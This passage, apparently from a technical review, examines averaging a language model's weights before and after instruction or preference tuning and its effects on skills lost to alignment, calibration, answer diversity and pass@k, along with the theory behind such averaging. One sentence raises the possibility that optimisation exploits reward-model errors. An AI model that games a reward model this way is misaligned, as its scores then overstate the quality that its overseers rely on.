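Judging by the paper's plots, the recommended model is probably 20 percent SFT model and 80 percent aligned model, or α = 0.8 if α is the aligned model's share. The paper never mentions changing its definition of α. Someone who uses the published formula with α = 0.2 may therefore discard most of the alignment training. Measuring the reward at both 0.2 and 0.8 would reveal the mistake.

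Even if the direction were settled, the claim "without hurting alignment" would cover only a few small models. It is also hard to reconcile with the team's broader finding that the remedies they tested, including interpolation, reduce the reward as they reduce the alignment tax.

### Limits of the evidence

The main model was small and weak even before RLHF, scoring about 17 out of 100 on reading comprehension. The Zephyr results extend the finding to a 7-billion-parameter model, which is still far smaller than the largest models.

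Some of the measured loss may come from a change in style. F1 counts the words that an answer shares with the reference. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "It was built in Paris", only one word in five matches, and the F1 score is 33 percent even though the answer is correct. Preference training often makes answers longer, so F1 can fall even when the model understands just as much. BLEU has a similar problem when a model adds comments to a translation. Averaging would still be useful if it restored short answers, but that wouldn't show that it had restored lost knowledge.

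The measure of alignment has weaknesses too. On OpenLLaMA, the team scored answers with a learned reward model, and rejection sampling selects whatever such a model scores highly. Some of the last gains in reward may therefore come from exploiting the reward model's errors, and people might judge an averaged model with a slightly lower reward to be just as good. The average reward also combines helpfulness with harmlessness, so it could stay the same while a model became more helpful but less harmless.

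The tests are also old and narrow, with no programming, mathematics or instruction following. In 2026, Kim and colleagues used the same HH data and tested knowledge (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval), code (HumanEval) and mathematics (GSM8K). They also used ARC Challenge, the only test in both studies. Their results show that the alignment tax persists in newer models and on more relevant skills, but they don't show that a ratio chosen for translation and reading comprehension also works for code.

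*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that ordinary SFT causes a severe alignment tax even before RLHF, on tests outside its training data that include GSM8K, MMLU and the difficult science questions in GPQA. A gentler form of SFT largely preserved those abilities, both before and after DPO. Interpolating between the SFT and RLHF models cannot recover what ordinary SFT lost, though averaging with the base model might. Song and Zheng's example of reducing the tax interpolates between pretrained and instruction-tuned weights, so it does not directly confirm the result of Lin and colleagues.

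### Later tests

*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) is the closest replication. It also interpolates between SFT and RLHF weights, and finds that this lowers the alignment tax but loses some reward. That supports the basic trade-off, but not the idea that a fixed ratio can lower the tax without losing reward. Because of this loss, the team instead combined the models during training, and tested that approach on Qwen and LLaMA models with 1.8 to 8 billion parameters.

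By 2026, interpolation had become a baseline for newer methods. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* compares its own training method with interpolation, LoRA and replay on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The safety training uses 10,000 examples and either SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO.

That design differs from the original in ways that affect the comparison. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, so the earlier endpoint is a finished assistant. Replay uses 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a set of rated assistant answers, instead of raw pretraining text. Developers who cannot obtain the pretraining data can therefore use replay, and these examples may cover an assistant's skills better than a random sample of the internet does. For these reasons, the 2023 ranking of interpolation above replay may not hold here. The paper also warns against relying on its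 overall average, which combines very different tests. The same caution applies to Lin and colleagues, whose conclusion about replay depends on the skill.

Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026) ran a more practical test in *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*. They work at the telecommunications company Orange and wanted models that could serve customers in Wolof, a language spoken mostly in Senegal, while keeping their French, English and general skills. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with DPO.

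After SFT, they tried a range of ratios and chose 40 percent original model and 60 percent adapted model (α = 0.6). After DPO, they chose equal shares of the original, SFT and DPO models. The equal average can also be written as

θ = θ_original + ⅔(θ_SFT − θ_original) + ⅓(θ_DPO − θ_SFT)

The final model thus keeps two-thirds of the change from SFT but only one-third of the change from DPO, much less than the 80 percent of preference training that Lin and colleagues probably meant. But the purposes differ. Almost all the DPO data were in English and none were in Wolof, so the stage served to strengthen general assistant behaviour while the model kept its new language.

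Lecorvé and colleagues also found that preference training and merging helped larger models more. Patching CLIP showed a similar pattern, which is some reason to think that results from a 3-billion-parameter model may understate how much averaging can help larger ones.

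## Calibration and output diversity between base and instruction-tuned weights

Lin and colleagues measured the alignment tax by counting lost skills, but instruction tuning can also change how confident a model is in its answers and how much those answers vary when the same question is repeated. Hu and colleagues measured both effects while interpolating between the released base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. Averaging the weights restored much of the lost calibration and often raised accuracy on knowledge questions, but instruction following got much worse at the same mixing ratios.

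### Measuring calibration

A well-calibrated model is correct on about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence. On a multiple-choice question, confidence is the probability the model assigns to the option it picks.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts N answers into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here B_m is the set of answers in bin m, acc is the share that are correct, and conf is their average confidence.

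Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 95 percent confidence and gets 45 right (75 percent). It answers another 40 with 55 percent confidence and gets 20 right (50 percent). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 5 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. A model that guesses randomly among ten options, with 10 percent confidence each time, is perfectly calibrated. The base version of Gemma-3-1B is close to this on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question. Its accuracy is 11.2 percent and its ECE is 0.07.

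### What instruction tuning does to confidence

Instruction tuning lowered Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 42.4 to 39.8 percent and raised its ECE from 0.02 to 0.53. ECE rose in all eight models that Hu and colleagues tested, while accuracy rose in four and fell in four. They describe the rise as tenfold, which fits most of the models, but ECE only tripled for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.06 to 0.19.

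Instruction tuning worsens calibration by inflating confidence. On GPQA, the average confidence of the larger Gemma-3 models rose from around 40 percent to over 90 percent, while their accuracy stayed at roughly a third.

Confident errors also become more common after instruction tuning on questions without answer options. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models 22,267 short factual questions. Wrong answers with at least 95 percent confidence were 10 to 35 times as common after tuning.

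Some of the increase in confident errors after tuning comes from the chat template, the formatting that marks a conversation's turns. In a separate comparison by Huang and colleagues, Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors as a base model, 1,630 after tuning with the template, and 864 after tuning without it. For Llama-3-8B the counts were 18, 637 and 108. Removing the template eliminated about half of the increase in Mistral and 85 percent in Llama. The weights clearly matter too, since confident errors remained far more common than in the base models, but these results don't seem to support Huang and colleagues' view that the weights account for most of the effect.

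Two other papers suggest why tuning might do this. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies a bias towards answers that the model treats as its own. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so optimising for them rewards confident guessing.

### Gemma-3-12B between the endpoints

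Hu and colleagues mainly used SLERP, which interpolates along an arc. The table shows their results for Gemma-3-12B. IFEval checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, such as a minimum length, and MATH Level 5 contains hard competition problems. All values except ECE are percentages.

| α | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.35 | 0.024 | 19.41 | 16.31 |
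| 0.2 | 43.94 | 0.125 | 26.62 | 26.59 |
| 0.4 | 44.25 | 0.219 | 40.67 | 38.75 |
| 0.6 | 43.76 | 0.311 | 48.24 | 46.75 |
| 0.8 | 42.13 | 0.395 | 67.10 | 52.87 |
| 0.9 | 41.43 | 0.430 | 76.16 | 55.06 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.82 | 0.533 | 77.08 | 55.82 |

At α = 0.4, accuracy on MMLU-Pro is 1.9 points above the base model's and 4.4 points above the instruction-tuned model's. ECE is 0.219, about 60 percent of the way back from the tuned model's value to the base model's. ECE changes almost in proportion to α, as one might expect, but accuracy peaks at an intermediate α, which is more surprising.

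But the same model would be a much worse assistant. It scores 40.7 percent on IFEval and 38.8 percent on hard mathematics, compared with 77.1 and 55.8 percent for the instruction-tuned model.

The averaged models are therefore "Pareto-superior", as the paper calls them, only on some measures. On MMLU-Pro accuracy and ECE, every averaged model dominates the instruction-tuned one, but none dominates the base model, which has the lowest ECE. If IFEval is included, the instruction-tuned model returns to the Pareto front, because no averaged model reaches its score of 77.1 percent. Including toxicity would also help keep it on the front, because toxicity rose as the weights moved towards the base model.

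Accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) don't always give the same result. On BBH, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, no averaged version of Gemma-3-12B matched the instruction-tuned model's 63.3 percent accuracy.

The type of test may also favour averaging. Hu and colleagues used a standard set-up for MMLU-Pro in which the model chooses an option without first writing out its reasoning, although people usually let an assistant reason before it answers. On MATH, where the models do write solutions, accuracy fell steadily as the base model's share grew.

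A ratio of 0.9 looks like a better tradeoff for Gemma-3-12B. It lowers IFEval and MATH by less than a point each and removes a fifth of the increase in ECE. Other models lose much more at that ratio. Llama-3.1-8B's IFEval score falls from 73.0 to 39.2 percent at α = 0.9, though Hu and colleagues present the result as a success because it slightly beats the instruction-tuned model on BBH (51.0 against 50.7 percent) and lowers ECE from 0.198 to 0.074.

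### Other models and other ways to average

The next table gives the most accurate SLERP average for each model on MMLU-Pro. Choosing the best ratio from Hu and colleagues' test results makes averaging look slightly better than it is.

| Model | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy | Best average | α | Tuned ECE | ECE of best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 30.6 | 0.4 | 0.642 | 0.215 |
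| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 44.3 | 0.4 | 0.533 | 0.219 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 0.478 | 0.219 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7 | 28.1 | 29.4 | 0.8 | 0.326 | 0.152 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 | 32.8 | 37.8 | 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 45.8 | 0.7 | 0.451 | 0.192 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7 | 37.7 | 37.7 | 0.9 | 0.191 | 0.064 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that averaging works better in larger models. Within Gemma-3, the gain over the instruction-tuned model rises from under 1 point at 4B to more than 4 points at 12B and 27B, and the curves become smoother, so the exact ratio matters less. Part of that rise occurs because the larger models lost accuracy during tuning, but the gain over the better of the base and instruction-tuned models also grows, from 0.8 to 2.5 points. Qwen2.5 fits the trend less well, since its largest gain, 5 points, is at 3B.

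The form of averaging made little difference to accuracy and calibration. If Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights, SLERP computes

θ(α) = [sin((1 − α)Ω) / sin Ω] θ_before + [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] θ_after

For small angles, sin x is close to x, so the SLERP formula reduces to ordinary linear interpolation. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, which probably explains why the two methods give such similar results. For Gemma-3-12B at α = 0.4, SLERP gave 44.25 percent accuracy and an ECE of 0.219, and linear interpolation gave 44.17 percent and 0.221. DARE-TIES, which randomly drops some of the changes from tuning and rescales the rest, gave 43.79 percent and 0.232.

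Instruction following was less predictable. At α = 0.6, SLERP and linear averages of Qwen2.5-7B had almost identical accuracy on MMLU-Pro (45.5 and 45.6 percent), but on IFEval the SLERP average scored 53.4 percent and the linear average 32.7 percent.

### Correcting confidence without changing the weights

Temperature scaling is a simpler way to correct overconfidence. It divides a model's raw scores (logits) by a number τ before turning them into probabilities:

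p = softmax(z / τ)

If two options have scores 3 points apart, the model gives the higher one a probability of 95 percent. Dividing the scores by a temperature of τ = 3 shrinks the gap to 1 and the probability to 73 percent. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the options doesn't change.

Hu and colleagues object that temperature scaling needs labelled examples for each task, cannot raise accuracy and does not improve open-ended writing. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) weaken the first objection in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* by fitting the temperature τ on unlabelled questions, with the base model as a reference. When the two models process a question similarly, the method mainly matches the tuned model's final probabilities to the base model's. When they diverge sharply at some layer, it puts more weight on matching how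 steadily each model's prediction settles in the layers after that.

Temperature scaling, with τ fitted using the base model and no labels, lowered the ECE of the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-27B from 0.238 to 0.052 and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.108 to 0.029. Fitting τ with labels brought the Llama model to 0.015. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Hu and colleagues, whose starting ECEs were much higher. For someone who only needs reliable confidence scores, temperature scaling is probably the better choice, since it doesn't change the model's answers or its instruction following and needs the base model only while fitting τ.

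Self-consistency samples several answers and takes the most common one. Agreement among the answers can also be used to measure confidence. Hu and colleagues argue that an overconfident model will keep repeating the same mistake, and that every sample requires more computation. Huang and colleagues' results support the first point. They sampled ten more answers to each question that a tuned model had confidently answered wrong, and 68.4 percent of the errors were stable, meaning the same false answer recurred.

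Those were short factual questions, though, and voting can work better when there are many ways to reach an answer. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) found that a vote among 30 solutions raised Qwen-3-8B's accuracy on 500 competition problems from 40.8 to 58.0 percent, before they trained the model themselves.

### More varied answers

An overconfident model also tends to produce similar answers each time. Hu and colleagues tested this with NoveltyBench, which gives models open-ended prompts, counts the distinct ideas in their answers and scores how useful the answers are. Some averages of Gemma-3-12B's base and instruction-tuned weights scored high on usefulness and gave more varied answers than the instruction-tuned model.

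The averaged models were also tested on SimBench, which asks a model to predict how a group of people will divide between answers. If a group splits 60 to 40, a model that gives the popular answer 95 percent has predicted the split badly, even though it identified the majority. The best averaged model scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the instruction-tuned one. Most of the improvement over the base model therefore came from instruction tuning, and averaging added another 2.2 points.

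Raising the sampling temperature also makes answers more varied, but often lowers their quality. *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka, 2026) compares this with taking the lower layers from the aligned model and the upper layers from the base model, without averaging any weights. On translation and summarisation with Llama 2, for at least 30 of the 31 possible splits, no temperature improved either quality or variety of wording without worsening the other. When they measured variety of meaning instead, the results for Qwen 2.5 were about the same as sampling from the base model at different temperatures. They used no chat templates, which probably put the aligned models at a disadvantage.

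### Recovering pass@k in reasoning models

Variety matters a great deal when a program can check many attempted solutions. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability ρ, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k

Training can raise average accuracy while lowering pass@k. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time. Its pass@1 is 50 percent and its pass@4 is 94 percent. After more training, it always solves the first problem but solves the second only 10 percent of the time. Average pass@1 rises to 55 percent, but average pass@4 falls to 67 percent, because extra attempts can't help with the first problem and seldom help with the second.

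Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, used SFT to train Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on mathematics problems for ten epochs and sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell. The solutions also became more alike, in both their final answers and their sequences of calculations.

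Averaging the latest checkpoint equally with one from the first epoch almost completely restored pass@k and also raised pass@1. Both endpoints were SFT models, which may be why averaging hurt performance less than it did on IFEval, where one endpoint was a base model.

Dang and colleagues explain the result with an upper bound on average pass@k, for k of at least 2:

E[pass@k] ≤ 1 − [(E[1 − ρ])² + Var(ρ)]^(k/2)

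The bias, E[1 − ρ], is the average error rate, and the variance, Var(ρ), is how much the success rate varies between problems. More SFT lowered the bias but raised the variance, as in the two-problem example. A high sampling temperature did the reverse. Averaging weights lowered both, and in tests on grade-school problems, no temperature brought an ordinary checkpoint up to the final averaged model's pass@k.

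The gain also appeared with methods that have to choose one answer. On 500 competition problems, the averaged Gemma model did 5 to 7 percent better than the final SFT checkpoint when a vote or a reward model picked among several solutions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on general reasoning data lost less variety, and its pass@k rose more slowly instead of falling. Averaging still helped, though that test had only 30 problems.

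Averaged weights also gave reinforcement learning a better starting point. Dang and colleagues continued training with GRPO, which samples a group of solutions and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Runs that started from averaged weights reached higher pass@1 with less data than runs that started from either the early or the final SFT checkpoint.

A simplified mathematical model with several equally good strategies and one bad one suggests why the starting point matters. Dang and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty and with small enough steps, GRPO and the simpler method REINFORCE eventually settle on a single good strategy, because whichever one happens to succeed early becomes more likely and so gets reinforced more often. If REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, it keeps the original proportions among the good strategies, so it can preserve existing variety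 but not add to it.

*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) addresses the loss of diversity during reinforcement learning itself, by replaying correct solutions that the base model could produce but that training has suppressed. Replay gave the best average pass@1 and pass@8 among the methods it compared, at two model sizes. Methods that directly rewarded diversity produced much more varied answers but often led to worse reasoning, so variety helps only when enough of the attempts are good.

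### Training a model to judge its own answers

Yeom and colleagues compared weight averaging with training a model to be calibrated. Their baseline, STaR, repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions. EPICAR also trains the model to judge whether a solution is right, using both correct and incorrect solutions. Confidence is the probability of "yes" when the model judges its own answer, divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) on competition mathematics, where averaging means interpolating with the original model's weights.

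| Model | Original | STaR | STaR, averaged | EPICAR | EPICAR, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.848 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.377 | 0.108 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.492 | 0.415 | 0.443 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.111 | 0.297 | 0.161 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.240 | 0.137 | 0.176 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.190 | 0.131 | 0.123 |

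Averaging barely changed STaR's calibration in most of these models. The original Llama models were already badly calibrated on this measure, and STaR left them about the same, so there was little for averaging to recover. EPICAR could improve on the original model because it added a new training signal.

Qwen-3-4B is a fairer test of averaging, since STaR raised its ECE from 0.093 to 0.273. The table shows results at α = 0.8, the ratio that Yeom and colleagues selected. At α = 0.2, averaging removed nearly all of the increase in ECE, bringing it down to 0.102. Accuracy was 41.8 percent, between the original model's 40.7 and STaR's 43.2, so averaging traded some accuracy for better calibration and did not produce the peak in accuracy that Hu and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro.

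EPICAR made calibration worse in the smallest model of each family, which Yeom and colleagues attribute to weak reasoning ability. Its results were also mixed on grade-school problems outside its training data, where ECE fell from 0.329 to 0.223 for Llama-3-8B but rose from 0.215 to 0.364 for Qwen-3-8B, even though both models became more accurate. EPICAR can also be combined with weight averaging. Averaging its version of Llama-3-8B with the original raised accuracy from 14.4 to 15.0 percent but also raised ECE slightly.

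## Why the average of two networks can work

Averaging the weights of two good networks usually produces a bad one, because networks are nonlinear and the averaged weights need not behave like either original. Yet averages of CLIP's weights before and after fine-tuning beat both originals, and so did some averages of Gemma-3's base and instruction-tuned weights on MMLU-Pro. Shared training history explains much of why such averages work at all, but it is less settled why they sometimes beat both originals.

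### Loss barriers

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how badly averaging can fail. They trained two copies of an untrained image classifier on the same data with the same settings, varying only the order of the images and the random alterations to them. They then tested networks along the straight line between the trained copies. Error rose to the level of random guessing for every architecture except a small one for recognizing handwritten digits.

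The loss barrier measures this rise. *Model Merging: Foundations and Algorithms* (2026), following Frankle and colleagues, compares the worst point on the line with the average of the endpoints:

barrier = max_α L(θ(α)) − ½[L(θ_before) + L(θ_after)]

Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the loss barrier between them is close to zero. Frankle and colleagues used the error rate instead of the loss, tried 30 values of the interpolation weight α, and treated a barrier below 2 percentage points as zero.

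This definition suits two networks that perform about equally well, but a base model and an aligned model differ on almost every measure. Suppose their error rates are 10 and 30 percent, and error rises steadily along the line between them. The highest error is 30 percent and the average of the endpoints is 20, so the formula gives a barrier of 10 points even though no averaged model is worse than the worse endpoint. Song and Zheng instead subtract the higher of the two endpoint losses, which gives zero here. That version is lenient because it would also give zero if every averaged model had an error of 30 percent.

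*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* uses a comparison that fits alignment better:

Acc(θ(α)) ≥ (1 − α)Acc(θ_before) + αAcc(θ_after)

The right-hand side is the accuracy one would get by keeping both models and sending each question to the later one with probability α. CLIP's averaged weights met this standard at every α on ImageNet and all five shifted test sets, but Gemma-3-12B's met it only on some tests. Based on the scores Hu and colleagues report, the Gemma average at α = 0.4 is 2.9 points above the standard on MMLU-Pro and 6.6 points above it on hard mathematics. On IFEval, the average is 1.8 points below the standard at α = 0.4 and 5.8 points below it at α = 0.6, so switching between the two models at random would have worked better for following instructions than averaging their weights.

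### Shared training

Frankle and colleagues next trained a single network for a while before copying it. For two small-image classifiers, the copies became linearly connected once they shared the first 1.5 percent of training in one case and 3 percent in the other. For two larger ImageNet classifiers, the copies had to share the first 16 and 20 percent. Copies that split later also had less time to drift apart, so the team repeated the small-image tests with a full-length training run after each split and got the same results.

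Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights share a long period of training. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) trained image networks on chest X-rays and on images in several styles. Two fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained weights generally had no barrier between them. Two runs from random weights had a clear barrier, even when both started from the same random weights.

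Pretraining also kept the runs closer together. On clip art, the straight-line distance between two fine-tuned networks was 178, compared with 822 for two trained from scratch. Song and Zheng give a bound that shows why distance matters:

L(midpoint) − ½[L(θ_before) + L(θ_after)] ≤ (c/8)‖θ_after − θ_before‖²

Here c limits how sharply the loss can curve. The possible rise in loss grows with the square of the distance, so for the same c it is 21 times as large for the clip art networks trained from scratch. Song and Zheng state the bound for models that have each reached a minimum of the loss, but it also holds for models that have not, such as an SFT model under the preference-training loss.

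Distance cannot be the whole explanation, though. On X-rays, the networks trained from scratch were only 28 percent farther apart than the fine-tuned ones, and there was still a barrier between them.

Shared pretraining does not guarantee that loss stays low along the straight line between two fine-tuned networks. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that text classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained model can settle in a few separate low-loss regions, and that classifiers in the same region tend to generalise in similar ways. Wortsman and colleagues also found loss barriers between fine-tuned image models, mainly at high learning rates.

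All of these experiments compare two networks that trained separately after a split. Recovering skills after alignment usually involves averaging a network with its own earlier weights, so the experiments are indirect evidence for that case. The CLIP results are closer to it.

### The same function with different weights

Much of the barrier between separately trained networks seems to come from how they arrange their weights, as in the earlier example of the swapped hidden units. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, allow many more rearrangements that leave the outputs unchanged. An attention head, for instance, uses its query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Multiplying W_Q by an invertible matrix M and W_K by the inverse transpose of M changes both matrices but not their product. (Some ways of encoding word positions restrict the choice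 of M.)

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, rearranged the weights of separately trained models before averaging them. They chose changes to both models that preserved each model's outputs and lowered the loss along the line between their weights. This nearly eliminated the loss barrier between language models with 160 million parameters and left only small barriers between models with billions of parameters.

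Shared history, which tends to preserve the arrangement, is therefore a convenient route to linear connectivity but apparently not the only one.

### Small changes are nearly linear

There is also a simple local argument for why averaging works. Let δ = θ_after − θ_before, and let f be the network's score for one possible answer, before it turns scores into probabilities. For a small enough δ, the score changes at a constant rate along the line:

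f(θ_before + αδ) ≈ f(θ_before) + αg

Here g is the slope of f in the direction δ. Setting α = 1 shows that g ≈ f(θ_after) − f(θ_before), and substituting this back gives

f(θ(α)) ≈ (1 − α)f(θ_before) + αf(θ_after)

The right-hand side is the average of the two models' outputs, so to first order, averaging the weights gives the same result as running both models and averaging their outputs.

The difference appears at second order. Let h = δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. The two procedures then give

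- averaged weights: f(θ_before) + αg + ½α²h
- averaged outputs: f(θ_before) + αg + ½αh

The gap is ½α(1 − α)h, which is largest at α = 0.5, where it equals h/8. Because h depends on the square of δ, doubling the change in the weights quadruples the gap.

Averaging two networks' weights can give a different result from averaging their outputs, even without a max or other nonlinear step, because weights are multiplied across layers. For example, in the network y = w₁w₂x with x = 1, if training moves both weights from 1 to 1.2, the output rises from 1 to 1.44, and the average output is 1.22. The averaged weights are both 1.1 and give 1.21, a gap of 0.01. If training moves both weights to 1.4 instead, the average output is 1.48 and the averaged weights give 1.44, so the gap is 0.04.

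Wortsman and colleagues carried the argument over to the loss:

L_weights − L_outputs ≈ ½α(1 − α)[−L″ + β²V]

L″ is the curvature of the averaged-weight model's loss along the line. If the loss forms a valley there, L″ is positive and favours averaging weights. V measures how much the gap between the two endpoints' scores varies across the possible answers, and β is a constant that calibrates the model's confidence. The V term always favours averaging outputs, but it is small when the endpoints are similar or the averaged model is confident. Under this formula, weight averaging can therefore do better than output averaging, as it did on unusual images in the *Model soups* experiments.

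In a test on 21 pairs of CLIP models, the approximation tracked the true difference closely once pairs involving the highest learning rate were excluded. That learning rate had moved the weights a long way.

How linear a network looks depends on where one measures the slope. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, fine-tuned CLIP separately on six image tasks. They took a model fine-tuned on one task, added a fifth of the weight change from another task, and compared the actual change in its outputs with the change predicted from the slope. The cosine similarity between the two, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, was 0.95 when they measured the slope at the fine-tuned model and 0.12 when they measured it at the original pretrained model.

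The slope turned by 45 degrees within roughly the first 20 steps of fine-tuning. Over the full distance to a merge of all six tasks, similarities were 0.67 to 0.79 with one slope measured at the fine-tuned model, and 0.96 to 0.99 with two slopes measured along the path.

CLIP is therefore almost linear over short distances, but not over the whole distance from its pretrained weights to its fine-tuned ones. In small trials on language models, the slope at the pretrained weights was somewhat more useful than it was for CLIP. These tests combine changes from different tasks, so they do not directly measure the line between a model and its own earlier version, but they still make it risky to assume that a network stays linear throughout fine-tuning.

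The local argument also leaves open why an average can beat both endpoints. It only turns that into a question about averaging outputs.

### Models that make different mistakes

Averaging outputs helps when two models are wrong about different things. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* separates this benefit from any effect of nearby weights by averaging the outputs of zero-shot CLIP with those of an independently trained classifier. The two models have different architectures, so their weights cannot be averaged. On the five shifted test sets, CLIP alone had an average accuracy of 73.4 percent and the other classifier 62.3 percent. Weighting their outputs equally raised accuracy to 75.9 percent. Combining different models can evidently beat both of them even when their weights are not connected. When the weights are connected, it is possible to get a similar benefit from one network.

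*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) found that WiSE-FT correctly classified many images that both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model had got wrong. On two of the test sets, this group was larger than the averaged model's net gain over the better of the two models, so the averaged model must also have got some images wrong that the better model had right.

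They explain it with an example. Suppose the training photographs show dogs with black fur on floors, cows with dotted fur on grass and camels with brown fur on sand. One model relies on an animal's shape and background, and another on its shape and fur. Both work well until they meet a brown dog on grass:

| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
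| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The two models make different mistakes, so averaging halves each mistake but leaves the score for "dog" unchanged. Background and fur are spurious features, which means they correlate with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Relying a little on many spurious features can be safer than relying heavily on a few.

Overconfidence in one model can spoil the average. If the second model's scores in the example were three times as large, the average would be 0.8 for "dog" and 0.9 for "camel". Lin, Tan and colleagues found that fine-tuned CLIP was overconfident on shifted images. Fine-tuning with methods that discourage extreme confidence improved WiSE-FT by about 1.9 points across the five test sets.

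Instruction tuning also inflates confidence, but results on MMLU-Pro give little support to the idea that language models therefore need an α below 0.5. The best ratios were 0.4 to 0.5 for Gemma-3 and 0.7 to 0.9 for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1.

### The feature-diversity formula

Yong Lin and colleagues extended this theory to the alignment tax in their RLHF paper. Suppose two models each use n features, of which they share n_o. Each feature independently fails with probability p, and a failed feature points to a class at random. A model adds up its features and picks the class with the most support.

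For a single model, the expected lead of the correct class is proportional to n(1 − p), while random variation in that lead grows as √n. Accuracy therefore depends on their ratio, (1 − p)√n.

Averaging two models doubles the expected lead to 2n(1 − p). Of the features involved, 2(n − n_o) belong to just one model. The n_o shared features each count twice, so each contributes four times as much variance. The total variance is proportional to 2(n − n_o) + 4n_o, or 2(n + n_o), and the ratio becomes

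2n(1 − p) / √(2(n + n_o)) = (1 − p)√2·n / √(n + n_o)

An increasing function F_p converts this ratio into an accuracy. With two classes, F_p(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x/√(p(2 − p)). The table shows the case n = 20, with accuracies computed at p = 0.8.

| | Argument of F_p | Accuracy with two classes |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 4.47(1 − p) | 82% |
| Average, no shared features | 6.32(1 − p) | 90% |
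| Average, 10 shared | 5.16(1 − p) | 85% |
| Average, all 20 shared | 4.47(1 − p) | 82% |

The gain is largest when the models share nothing and disappears when they use identical features.

However, this calculation describes averaging outputs. In the paper's formal definition, the averaged model applies an averaged classifier to averaged features. A shared feature then counts double in both places, or four times as much as an unshared one. The same reasoning gives

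(1 − p)√2(n + n_o) / √(n + 7n_o)

With 10 of 20 features shared, this is 4.47(1 − p), no better than one model. Under this definition, averaging helps only if the models share fewer than half their features, so the published formula seems to overstate the benefit of averaging weights. A fine-tuned model probably shares many features with the model it came from.

The proof also assumes a classification task, a single layer that either uses a feature or ignores it, and an equally weighted average of the two models. It further assumes that all features are equally strong and orthogonal (so none interferes with another), and that there is little other noise. These assumptions leave out text generation, interactions between layers and differences in confidence.

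Lin and colleagues treat a model's older language skills as one task and alignment as another. If two tasks have no classes in common, their theory predicts that averaging leaves the accuracy on both unchanged. In practice, averaged models recovered translation ability but lost reward. Language tasks all use the same vocabulary, so making one answer more likely must make others less likely. The theory can explain why averaging sometimes helps two tasks at once, but not the usual trade-off between them.

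They also use the theory to argue that averaging should help most in the lower layers, where different tasks need similar features, and an experiment on separate groups of layers supported this. But similar layers also tend to share features, which reduces the predicted gain. In an X-ray network that Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned, similarity to the pretrained model's features fell from 0.62 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theory doesn't determine which effect should be larger.

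### Flat minima and Bayesian averaging

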